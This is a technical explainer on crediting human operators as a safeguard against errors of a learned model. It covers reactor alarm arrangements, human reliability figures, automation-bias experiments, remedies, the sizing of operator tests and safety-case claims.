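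A newer method from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, replaces the five levels with a more specific analysis. The analyst identifies how the first failure changes the context of the next action, works out which tasks and conditions this affects, and recalculates the chance of error. This suits arrangement D better than a choice between "moderate" and "high", because the analyst would have to write down what the operator sees when the model is wrong, such as whether the screen shows the raw sensor readings or only the proposed feed rate. The owner could also use those details to find ways to reduce the dependence, such as adding a second temperature sensor that the model does not use, or having operators enter their own set-point before the proposal appears.

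### What false alarms cost

False alarms are absent from the formula for the alarm route, but they still raise the accident rate, because they affect how operators respond.

Suppose the model checks the reactor once a minute and gives a false alarm on 0.01% of checks. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so the operator will get about 53 false alarms a year. The reactor has 0.1 runaways a year and the model catches 95% of them, which makes 0.095 true alarms a year, or one about every ten and a half years. The operator will therefore get more than 550 false alarms for each true one. Because a model's errors cluster, the false alarms may come in bursts instead of once a week, but the average stays the same.

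In arrangement A, every false alarm stops the reactor. If each one ruins a batch worth $300,000, the owner loses about $16 million a year. That is a strong commercial reason to choose B, but the operator in B has no way to check an alarm in time. If the operator stops the batch at every alarm, B saves no money. Waiting to see whether the temperature rises would save most of the $16 million, but the operator would then act too late on the one alarm in 550 that is real.

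If the operator comes to ignore half of all alarms, the accident rate in B rises from 0.0145 to 0.0525 a year, although the model and its 5% miss rate have not changed.

The same effect can make a more sensitive model more dangerous. Suppose a developer lowers the alarm threshold, which cuts misses from 5% to 2% but produces so many more false alarms that the operator fails to act on 20% of alarms instead of 10%. In A, the accident rate falls from 0.005 to 0.002. In B, it rises from 0.0145 to 0.0216. A developer who tunes the model on recorded data alone would see only the fall in misses and call it an improvement in both arrangements.

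### Which error matters most on each route

The formulas also show where effort will reduce risk the most. The table gives the effect of halving either the model's error rate or the operator's. The error is a miss in A, B and C, and a dangerous proposal in D. The figures for D assume high dependence.

| Arrangement | Annual rate now | With half the model's errors | With half the operator's errors |
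|---|---|---|---|
| A: accidents | 0.0050 | 0.0025 | No operator |
| B: accidents | 0.0145 | 0.0123 | 0.0098 |
| C: accidents | 0.0000725 | 0.0000613 | 0.0000488 |
| D: dangerous set-points let through | 1.05 | 0.53 | 1.03 |

On the control route, misses decide the accident rate and false alarms decide the cost of running the plant.

On the alarm route, the operator's failures to act do more harm than the model's misses. A developer can still influence these failures, mainly through the number of false alarms. Once the model misses only a few per cent of runaways, reducing misses further is worth little if it makes operators trust the alarm less.

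Arrangement C follows the same pattern as B, but the shutdown makes the rate 200 times lower. If the owner improved the shutdown until it met the target alone, the alarm would be purely advisory, and its misses would no longer affect whether the plant was safe enough. The main concern would then be misleading output, because it could lead an operator to take actions that create extra demands on the shutdown.

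On the approval route, wrong recommendations matter most. Training operators to miss half as many dangerous set-points when working independently would barely change the result in D, because at high dependence most failures come from operators following the model. Halving the number of dangerous proposals would halve the result. Halving the dependence would also cut it by roughly half, to about 0.58 a year.

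When the model filters alarms, the operator does not see the ones it suppresses. The operator's skill therefore does not enter the calculation for those alarms, and a wrongly suppressed alarm is as serious as a miss in arrangement A.

### Established limits on operator credit

The process industry has for decades counted operators' responses to alarms as risk reduction, and it has settled on modest figures. HSE assumes that in a well-designed system an operator fails to take the correct action on 1 demand in 10. With exceptional care over alarm management, instructions and training, and with continued monitoring, 1 in 100 may be achievable, but HSE would not accept a lower figure.

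Under HSE's guidance on operator response, an alarm that reduces the risk of a major accident by a factor of up to ten is a low-integrity function. It needs more documentation, training and testing than an ordinary alarm. An alarm that reduces the risk by a larger factor is a safety instrumented system under IEC 61511, the process industry's counterpart to IEC 61508. IEC 61511 allows an operator to be part of such a system.

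EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems* (2024), is the latest edition of a widely used guide from an association of equipment users. For a claimed risk reduction factor above ten, EEMUA requires a design that meets safety integrity level 1 or higher and an average probability of failure on demand below 0.1 for the whole function, including the operator's action.

The factor of ten applies to the whole function, so the learned model's misses count as well as the operator's failures. In arrangement B the function fails on 14.5% of demands, so it reduces risk by a factor of only 6.9. The operator's 10% failure rate would use up the entire allowance even if the model never missed a runaway. With a model that misses 5%, the operator could fail on no more than about 5.3% of alarms, roughly half the rate HSE regards as typical. Claiming a factor of ten for this reactor's alarm therefore assumes a perfect model,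 a better operator or both.

HSE lists the conditions that EEMUA 191 attaches to safety-related alarms, and several of them are awkward for a learned model:

- The alarm system should be independent of the process control system. A model that takes its temperature, pressure and flow readings from the control system does not meet this condition.
- Each alarm should have a written response that is simple, obvious and invariant. A fixed limit on temperature always means the same thing, whereas a model may sound the same alarm for a blocked coolant line and for an unusual feed. "Shut the reactor down" is invariant, but an operator who has to investigate first is following a different procedure.
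- The alarm should stand out from others, have the highest priority and stay on view while it is active.
- The plant should state and verify the workload and performance that it claims for its operators.

*Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* calls it inappropriate to assume a failure probability of 0.1, and so a tenfold risk reduction, where operators face nuisance alarms or floods of alarms and have no response procedures. If the plant has not reviewed its alarms systematically, or has not shown that the alarm system performs acceptably, the paper recommends assuming that the alarm fails on at least half of all demands.

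At that figure, arrangement C would have 0.00025 accidents a year and miss its target. An alarm that sounds about once a week does not overload anyone, but one that is false more than 99% of the time is a nuisance alarm. The owner of C would need evidence that operators still act on the alarm before using 10%.

HSE's guidance on operator response does not specify what reliability an engineer should assign to a particular operator. HSE warns that formal methods for estimating human reliability must be applied by experts and are themselves subject to error. *Getting the most from your safety alarms* (Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands, 2016) notes that engineers generally measure risk reduction in factors of 10, 100 or 1,000, which suits such rough estimates. Engineers should read a claimed risk reduction factor of 6.9 as "somewhat less than ten".

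### Controllability in road vehicles

Car makers credit the driver at an earlier stage. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often vehicles are in situations where it could do harm, and its controllability. Controllability is how readily the driver or other people involved can avoid the harm, and it has four classes, from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

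The three ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level, which runs from A to D, and D requires the most rigour. If engineers judge an event easier to control, the level can fall. The level therefore already includes the driver's contribution, as the rating of the 737 MAX's software included the pilots', so engineers should not credit it again.

The class can also differ between two errors of the same model. A driver can feel an unwanted pull on the steering wheel and resist it, but if a pedestrian warning fails to sound, a driver relying on it gets no signal to react to.

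Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) argue in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that drivers may become complacent because they think the assistance is cleverer than it is, and may stop monitoring the steering. With long use, they may also lose some of the skill they need to take over. Harm can then occur without any malfunction. The standard's definition of a hazard does not cover such cases, so the paper recommends widening it. A controllability class assigned after tests with alert drivers in an unfamiliar car may therefore be too favourable for the same drivers a year later.

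### Are these numbers false precision?

Many engineers distrust calculations of this kind. An article from the International Society of Automation describes a continuing debate about how much safety engineers can credibly attribute to alarms, and maintains that human performance can only be estimated, not predicted or calculated. Simon French of Manchester Business School observes that human reliability analysis began by treating people like any other component, with a failure probability to feed into a fault tree. But an operator, unlike a valve, can become sceptical of alarms after 50 false ones.

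The model's miss rate is also uncertain. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, point out that IEC 61508's part on software does not require engineers to quantify failure probabilities. Suppose the 5% miss rate came from a test in which the model missed 5 of 100 recorded runaways. The true rate could be as high as about 10% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), and even that limit holds only if future runaways resemble the recorded ones.

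Kaindl and Kramer would still quantify the model, but more cautiously. They propose adding a margin to the measured error, so that the total exceeds the true error with a chosen probability, and using this upper bound in the hazard calculation. The idea is sound, but they acknowledge that the bounds available for deep neural networks were still orders of magnitude away from the measured errors. An engineer using such a bound for the reactor would probably have to give the model no credit.

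The important conclusions do not depend on precise inputs, which is the best reply to the critics. Arrangement B is worse than A for any operator who sometimes fails to act and has no other source of information, whatever the exact percentages. The effect of dependence in D is so large that it would still matter if the 5% were really 2% or 10%. Swain and Guttmann admit that much of their handbook rests on their own judgement, and they claim only that its probabilities are adequate for comparing designs within a plant and for rough comparisons between plants.

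An owner who writes "the operator will respond to the alarm" without giving a number still assumes a failure probability, in this case zero, but doesn't have to defend it. If the owner gives a figure such as 10%, someone can compare it with the alarm log.

The NRC published a comparison of such estimates with the examination results of nuclear plant operators, who failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks. Examiners used a standard method to predict error probabilities for a random sample of 162 tasks, and the predictions were off by a factor of two on average. That is reasonably accurate for predictions of human behaviour, but an average can hide much larger errors on single tasks, and operators in an examination know they are being watched.

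An error of that size doesn't change the comparison between A and B, but it determines whether C meets its target. C has about 0.00005 accidents a year and meets its target comfortably if the operator fails on 5% of alarms, but has 0.00012 and misses it if the operator fails on 20%. The calculated 0.0000725 therefore shows only that C is close to its target. An owner who needs to be sure should spend the money on the shutdown, because if its failure rate were 0.1%, the difference between 5% and 20% would not affect whether C meets its target.

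## Testing whether operators catch model errors

An owner who takes operator credit in arrangement D needs to know how often operators accept a dangerous set-point. The calculated answer varies by a factor of ten depending on how closely the operator follows the model. Since no formula can determine how closely a particular operator does so, it has to be measured by giving people wrong outputs and counting how many they catch.

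*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a person overseeing an AI system can reduce harm. The person can take over when the system fails or reaches its limits, detect and override individual errors, or work with the system so well that the two together outperform either alone. Operator credit on the approval route depends on detecting individual errors. Many experiments instead measure whether people make better decisions on average with a model than without one, which they can do while still catching few of the model's errors.

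### Doctors who received wrong advice

Most of the recent experiments involve doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial that ran from June to August 2025, researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. A random half could consult error-free recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

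Physicians with error-free advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases was about 62%. The trial had no group without advice, so it measures only how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than with correct advice. Some of the physicians who erred might also have erred with no advice.

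*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested doctors with a model's own errors. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant generated possible diagnoses in every consultation, but displayed them to the doctor during the conversation only in a random selection.

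When the suggestion was displayed, it was wrong in 51 consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 (57%). When it was hidden, it was wrong in 47 consultations, and the doctors reached the same wrong diagnosis on their own in 19 (40%). Without the unaided consultations for comparison, the advice would have appeared to cause all 29 errors. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the gap between the two rates was 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to +37. The advice may therefore have added nothing to the doctors' errors or nearly doubled them.

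The whole 57% counts for operator credit, because the patient is misdiagnosed whether or not the doctor would have made the same mistake alone. The 40% is useful for choosing a remedy. A different display may help if the advice misleads people, but if the case is hard for both the person and the model, the person needs other information, such as a further test. Under the THERP formula, the two figures imply a degree of dependence of about 0.28, between "moderate" and "high", though the confidence interval runs from zero to above "high".

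The researchers chose difficult cases, so the 57% probably overstates how often doctors would follow wrong suggestions in everyday practice. One listed affiliation is the company that makes the assistant.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 radiologists in the United States on 20 cases each. Some worked without help, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed a single diagnosis 31% of the time, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning 30%, and the top entry in a ranked list of five 80%.

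Doctors commonly use ranked lists to keep alternatives in mind, so the 80% is surprising. But GPT-4 made few errors for the radiologists to catch. It misdiagnosed 4 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning and put the wrong diagnosis first in 7 of its lists. Since it erred on partly different cases in the two formats, some of the gap between 30% and 80% may come from differences between the cases.

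These results are less extreme than those of the best-known earlier experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The product did not exist, and a real one that was wrong on 30% of images would not stay in use for long, so the figures do not apply directly to a clinic. They do suggest that experience reduces the effect of wrong suggestions but does not eliminate it.

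*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports a reader study in which clinicians recorded their own diagnosis before they saw the model's. Across 1,300 assessments, clinicians changed 384 wrong diagnoses to right ones after seeing the model's advice, and 46 right ones to wrong ones. How well they resisted the model's errors depends on a smaller set of cases, those in which the clinician began with the right answer and the model disagreed. The final diagnosis was wrong in 13 of these cases and right in at most 33, so clinicians lost a correct diagnosis at least 28% of the time when the model contradicted it.

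| Experiment | Wrong advice that people followed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 57% | 40% made the same error unaided |
| Spitzer and colleagues, single diagnosis | 31% | Other formats |
| Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning | 30% | Other formats |
| Spitzer and colleagues, ranked list | 80% | Other formats |
| *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* | At least 28%, where the clinician was right at first | The same clinician's first diagnosis |

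None of these results is close to the 5% figure for an independent operator in arrangement D. If the reactor's operators accepted 57% of dangerous set-points, they would let through more than one a year, about as many as calculated for high dependence. The medical figures are a reason to test the operators, but they cannot replace the test, because a bad set-point may be easier to recognise than a rare disease.

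Some people resist wrong advice well. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied quiz teams that could consult AI systems. Teams that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one only 1.7% of the time, and they more often ignored correct advice. The 1.7% is based on all the occasions when a team was right at first, including many when the AI presumably agreed, so teams presumably followed a larger share of the wrong answers they were given. Agreement had a stronger effect than contradiction. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to take up correct help 64.5% of the time. An owner who adds a second model to check the first should expect the same problem whenever both are wrong.

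### When the model stays silent

Research on automation bias began with cases in which the aid fails to prompt the operator. These are harder to catch than a wrong recommendation because the operator has nothing to question. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today (2000), the participants were 80 students, half of whom had the aid. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better than those who had it.

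The aided students overlooked events that the computer failed to report and followed wrong prompts that contradicted their instruments. A report on the same research, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, compares performance on identical events and attributes the overlooked ones to the presence of the aid, because people without it did not show the same lapse. The aided group did modestly better on events that the aid handled correctly.

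The students could see working instruments throughout, unlike the operator in arrangement B. An experiment on misses in arrangement B makes sense only if the owner installs an independent gauge and claims that operators will use it to notice what the model overlooks. The owner cannot determine how often operators catch misses by testing operators who have only the gauge, because people watch their instruments less closely once an alarm is supposed to do it for them.

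### When the model decides how many people look

The largest trial in this field, the Swedish MASAI trial, tested radiologists and a learned model working together in real use. The model gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read each low-risk mammogram, and two read each high-risk one. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Using the score this way is a mild form of the filtering route, because a wrongly low score removes the second reader but one radiologist still sees the mammogram.

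The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* gives final results for 105,934 women, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI arrangement passed because the upper limit of that interval was below the 20% increase the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate. It also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

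ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The confidence interval also includes an 18% increase, so the trial supports "not much worse" and leaves "better" unproven.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI. Screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, while interval cancers fell by only 11, from 93 to 82. Two random groups of almost equal size should develop about the same number of cancers, so most of the additional ones would probably not otherwise have come to light within the two years. Finding them early may well help those women, but it raises sensitivity without preventing many interval cancers.

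MASAI has great advantages for assessing an arrangement like this. The errors were the model's own, cancer was as rare as it is in practice, and the trial counted interval cancers, which are close to the harm itself. However, it took two years of follow-up on more than 100,000 women to obtain 175 interval cancers. The result is also specific to one AI system, one type of mammography machine and moderately to highly experienced radiologists. The interval-cancer rate does not separate the cancers the model found from those the readers caught after a wrong score, so it gives engineers no catch rate to use elsewhere.

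### Better overall and still misled

In several experiments, people did better with a model even though they followed some of its errors. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court documents against a list of requirements, and those with an AI assistant were more accurate than those without. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided people judged correctly, but they gained more from the correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones. The same was true of the Spanish doctors, whose top three diagnoses included the right one in 75% of aided consultations and 62% of unaided ones, after adjustment.

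Other results are less encouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that, on 122 questions where a model had low confidence, seeing the model's two most likely answers made people much more accurate when the model was right but not meaningfully more accurate when it was wrong. People can also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

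Most of the apparent conflict disappears because advice can improve people's overall accuracy even if they do much worse when it is wrong. Suppose unaided people are right 80% of the time, correct advice raises this to 90%, and wrong advice lowers it to 40%. If the model is wrong once in 20 times, aided people are right 87.5% of the time. Rarer model errors have less effect on this average, which makes it a poorer measure of how people respond to them.

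The right measure depends on the claim. A missed disease harms the patient equally whether the doctor missed it alone or because of bad advice, so a hospital can reasonably adopt a tool that reduces missed diagnoses overall. An owner who takes operator credit claims only that the operator protects the plant against the model's errors, and better yields from 999 good set-points are not evidence of that.

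### Remedies and their measured effects

Asking people to record their own judgement before they see the model's is a popular remedy, but there is little direct evidence that it works. The ear study used this procedure but had no comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so it cannot show whether the procedure helped. Two other papers support the idea indirectly. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent judgements from a person and a model was more accurate than giving the person the model's advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answer did not show the same pattern of being helped only when the model was right.

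In arrangement D, the operator could use readings independent of the model to set a range of acceptable feed rates, and the control system would reject any proposed rate outside that range.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, from a trial of warning signals. The researchers gave 72 physicians six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). As a rough comparison, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores on a similar measure by 14 points in the trial with ChatGPT-4o.

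Qazi and colleagues derived the traffic light from three language models of different families, not from ChatGPT's own confidence, so it worked as a second opinion and would miss any error that all three shared. Because the physicians received the traffic light and the benchmark figure together, the trial cannot show whether the figure contributed anything.

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help operators catch model errors. Jabbour and colleagues reported in 2023 that explanations did not reliably protect clinicians from a deliberately biased model. Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis, and they suggest that the reasoning helps doctors identify errors. But the two groups followed wrong diagnoses about equally often, 30% and 31% of the time, which gives little support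 to that suggestion. Part of the improvement may come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not.

Leaving out the model's conclusion may work better than explaining it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several displays for people checking facts, using only examples on which the model had low confidence. Showing people the evidence the model had found, without its verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model was right. When the model was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, not meaningfully different from the 61.5% they scored unaided. The other displays helped more when the model was right but did more harm when it was wrong. A comparable display for the reactor would show the operator the temperature and flow trends that the model identifies as important, and let the operator choose the set-point.

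In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested whether reducing the number of alarms in a control room reduces errors. They recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. In the hardest scenario, a cooling fault heated the reactor while alarms flooded the screen, and participants had to keep the temperature under control for 18 minutes. Those whose system filtered out non-critical alarms made fewer errors than those who received them all (p = 0.034). In two scenarios with few alarms, the filter made no difference to errors.

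That result is one of 31 comparisons between the two groups, and one or two of those would look significant by chance alone. The filter also removed real but unimportant alarms, so the result does not apply directly to the false alarms in arrangement B.

In an experiment on two-person crews, Skitka and colleagues found that training about automation bias reduced the number of wrong prompts people followed but not the number of events they overlooked when the system gave no prompt. Two people were as likely as one to make either error, so a second operator at the same screen may add less protection than analysts would assume in a calculation. The 20 hours of training in the Pakistani trial did not prevent the loss of accuracy either, but the trial had no untrained group to show whether training reduced the loss.

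A short warning can substantially reduce how often people miss a model's errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people classified samples by their proportions of dark and light cells, with advice from a system that was wrong about one type of sample. People who read that the system was 20% wrong misclassified 13% of those samples. The rate was 20% for people who read that it was 80% correct, which is the same information, and 29% for people who read neither statement. The warning did not affect performance when the advice was right. The experiment does not show whether the warning would still work after six months of correct advice.

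In an experiment with professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making the pilots accountable for the outcome had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may be due more to the pilots themselves than to accountability.

| Remedy | Effect on wrong outputs | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
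| Own judgement first | No direct measurement | No comparison with showing the advice at once |
| Second opinion shown as a traffic light | Reasoning score up 7.6 points | Score covers right and wrong advice together |
| Step-by-step explanation | None visible: 30% followed, 31% without | Few distinct errors |
| Evidence without a verdict | No harm when the model was wrong, 8 points gained when it was right | Fact-checking, not a control room |
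| Fewer alarms | Fewer errors during an alarm flood | One of 31 comparisons, mostly students |
| Training about automation bias | Fewer wrong prompts followed, no fewer events overlooked | Simulated flight |
| Warning of a 20% error rate | Errors down from 29% to 13% | Simple task, short experiment |

### Designing a test for one installation

The owner can't take the catch rate for a particular reactor from published figures, and so has to test the plant's own operators. For arrangement D, the owner should decide before the test what counts as a catch, such as rejecting a dangerous set-point or changing it to a safe one within the time allowed. The test also has to count the sound proposals that operators refuse, because an operator who rejects everything would catch every error.

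The test errors should come from the model itself. Engineers can run it on simulated batches and on records it has not trained on, and keep the proposals that would have been dangerous. Researchers often construct errors instead. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reversed the correct recommendation in 6 of 24 trials and used errors plausible enough to need checking. Reversing the answer suits a yes-or-no question about an X-ray, but a real bad set-point may come with a faulty sensor reading that makes it look right to the operator too, and an invented one may lack such a reading. If the model makes too few dangerous errors to fill a test, the engineers can add invented ones but should report the catch rates for real and invented errors separately.

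During the test, operators should have their usual screens, other alarms and other duties, and work shifts of normal length. The time available per output can alone determine the result. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants oversaw an AI system that graded student tests and had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds for each. They often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The operator in D has the opposite problem, with only five or six proposals a day that are nearly always sound.

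The test should use the people who will do the job. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice, so a test on students may underestimate how well a plant's operators catch errors. But in an experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, most physicians gave more doses of a drug to patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as sensitive to it. This did not depend on how reliable they thought the system was, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for a test.

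The test should record which screens the operator opened, what they did and when, so that the assessor doesn't have to rely on the operator's memory. In a study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots sometimes recalled seeing indications that had never appeared.

### The unaided comparison

A separate group of operators should handle the same situations without the model's proposals and choose their own set-points from the readings. Their errors show how hard the situations are. If they choose a dangerous feed rate in 5% of the situations, and operators who see the proposals accept a dangerous rate in 40%, the display is at fault. If both figures are 40%, operators lack information, and changing the display will achieve little.

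*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that the baseline has to come from people whom the model has not influenced, because when a person's judgement already agrees with the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on it. According to *Beyond AI advice*, researchers can get the baseline by asking each person for a judgement before and after the advice, or by comparing a group that receives advice with one that does not.

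Asking each operator for a judgement before and after seeing the model's output needs fewer participants, but it changes the task, because recording a judgement first may make people more independent of the model. An owner should use this method only if operators will follow the same procedure in service. Otherwise the test may overstate how well they will catch model errors.

### Why rare errors are hard to test

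Arrangement D produces 1 dangerous proposal in 1,000, so a test with 59 dangerous proposals at that rate would need 59,000 proposals in total, or almost 30 years' worth. Any practical test therefore has to plant errors more often than they occur in operation.

A test with frequent errors is likely to overstate how well operators catch them in service. An operator who has found two bad set-points in a morning will look for another, whereas an operator in service may see hundreds of sound proposals before a dangerous one. Most of the experiments on doctors presented wrong advice in a quarter to a half of cases, and people still followed much of it, so a high error rate does not guarantee vigilance. But if operators do well in a test with a high error rate, the result shows only what they can do when they have reason to be suspicious.

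The assessor has two partial remedies. One is to analyse each operator's first error separately, since until then the operator has had no sign that anything is wrong. The other is to vary the error rate, with one error in 20 proposals for some operators and one in 100 for others. If the second group catches a smaller share of its errors, the catch rate in service will probably be lower still, and the owner should not claim the higher figure.

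Arrangement B allows a more realistic test of the response to alarms. Its operator cannot tell a false alarm from a real one in time, so the response to a false alarm is good evidence of the response to a real one. A year of the plant's log contains about 53 such tests, which occur at the actual rate and under normal workload. The log does not test whether the operator catches the model's misses.

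### How many errors the test needs

Suppose operators catch every error in a test. If their true catch rate is $p$ and each trial is independent, the chance of catching all $n$ errors is $p^n$. To claim a catch rate of at least $p$ with 95% confidence, the test needs enough errors to make a perfect score unlikely for anyone worse:

$$p^n \le 0.05 \quad\text{or}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p}$$

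To show with 95% confidence that operators catch at least 95% of model errors, a test needs 59 errors, and operators must catch all of them. If their true catch rate were 95%, the probability of catching all 59 would be $0.95^{59}$, or about 0.048. If operators miss one error, the test needs 93 errors in total.

| Catch rate to demonstrate | Errors needed if operators catch all | Errors needed if they fail to catch one |
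|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The 90% row matches the 1 failure in 10 that HSE assumes for a well-designed alarm, and the 99% row matches the best figure HSE would accept. The owner must choose the size of the test in advance, because adding trials until the score is good enough means the result no longer has 95% confidence.

The test is harder to pass than it looks from the table, because operators who catch exactly 95% of errors have only a 5% chance of catching all 59. To have an 80% chance of passing, they would need to catch about 99.6% of errors. A larger test that allows a few misses gives the same confidence and is fairer to good operators.

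The calculation also depends on independent trials, and repeated trials on the same operator are not independent. Suppose that one operator in four accepts whatever the model proposes and the others catch every error, so the true catch rate is 75%. An assessor who picks three operators at random and gives each of them 20 errors has a 42% chance of picking three careful ones. The test then produces 60 catches out of 60, which appears to support a claimed catch rate of 95%. With 59 different operators and one error each, the chance of a perfect score would be less than one in 10 million. The assessor can't detect the problem from the perfect score, because it shows no differences between operators.

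Similar errors cause the same difficulty. If 59 operators see the same bad set-point, the test shows only whether operators can recognise that set-point. Twenty versions of a runaway that starts with a partly blocked coolant line are also closer to one error than to twenty. Cusacovich and colleagues allowed for both problems with a statistical model that had separate terms for differences between doctors and between cases. This works when a test includes some failures. The assessor should plan the analysis before seeing the results.

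A plant with 12 operators can avoid much of the problem by testing all of them, with five different errors each, spread over several weeks. If three of the 12 accept everything, the test will reveal it. Catching all five errors only supports a claim that an operator catches at least about 55% of errors, so the test is better at finding operators who never check than at ranking those who do. The plant also needs to test new operators before relying on their approval.

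## Building the safety case for decision support

A test of this kind measures only how often a plant's operators catch the model's errors. The owner also needs evidence that operators are allowed to stop a batch without asking a manager, and that the backup shutdown still works when the model's sensors fail. In a safety case, the owner presents all this evidence and explains how it fits together. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment.

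### The claims and their evidence

When a model informs a person who then acts, the owner has to establish seven claims. This working list does not come from a standard.

1. The assessor has correctly identified the route from the model's output to the hazard.
2. The model's errors stay within a stated bound under stated conditions of use.
3. The operator can notice the errors that matter from information that does not come from the model.
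4. The operator has enough time, the authority to act and a safe alternative.
5. Operators catch errors at the rate the owner claims.
6. The other safeguards are independent of both the model and the operator.
7. If the model stops working, the plant has a workable fallback.

Design drawings are weak evidence for claim 1 because they show only what the designers intended. An assessor learns more from the installed system by listing every place the output goes, checking what happens when nobody responds to it, and watching an ordinary shift.

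Claim 2 needs the conditions of use as well as a number. Burton writes this kind of requirement as a contract, in which the model's output must satisfy certain guarantees whenever the input satisfies certain assumptions. Nobody can check every possible input, so in practice the contract becomes a probability:

$$\Pr(\text{guarantees met}\mid\text{assumptions hold}) \ge AC$$

$AC$ is the acceptance criterion, the lowest probability the assessor will accept. For the reactor's alarm, the assumptions might be that the batch uses a feed in the records and that every sensor is in calibration. The guarantee might be that the alarm sounds at least ten minutes before the runaway becomes unstoppable. The contract does not cover a new feed or a drifting sensor, so the owner also needs evidence that the assumptions hold in service.

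A developer's own test results for a model may not hold where the model is used. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that when outsiders tested the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning tool already in wide use in hospitals, it detected only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

For claim 3, Gaube and colleagues give three conditions that an assessor can check separately. The relevant information must be available in time, the person must be able to notice it, and the person must interpret it correctly. An independent temperature reading on a screen that operators never open meets only the first condition.

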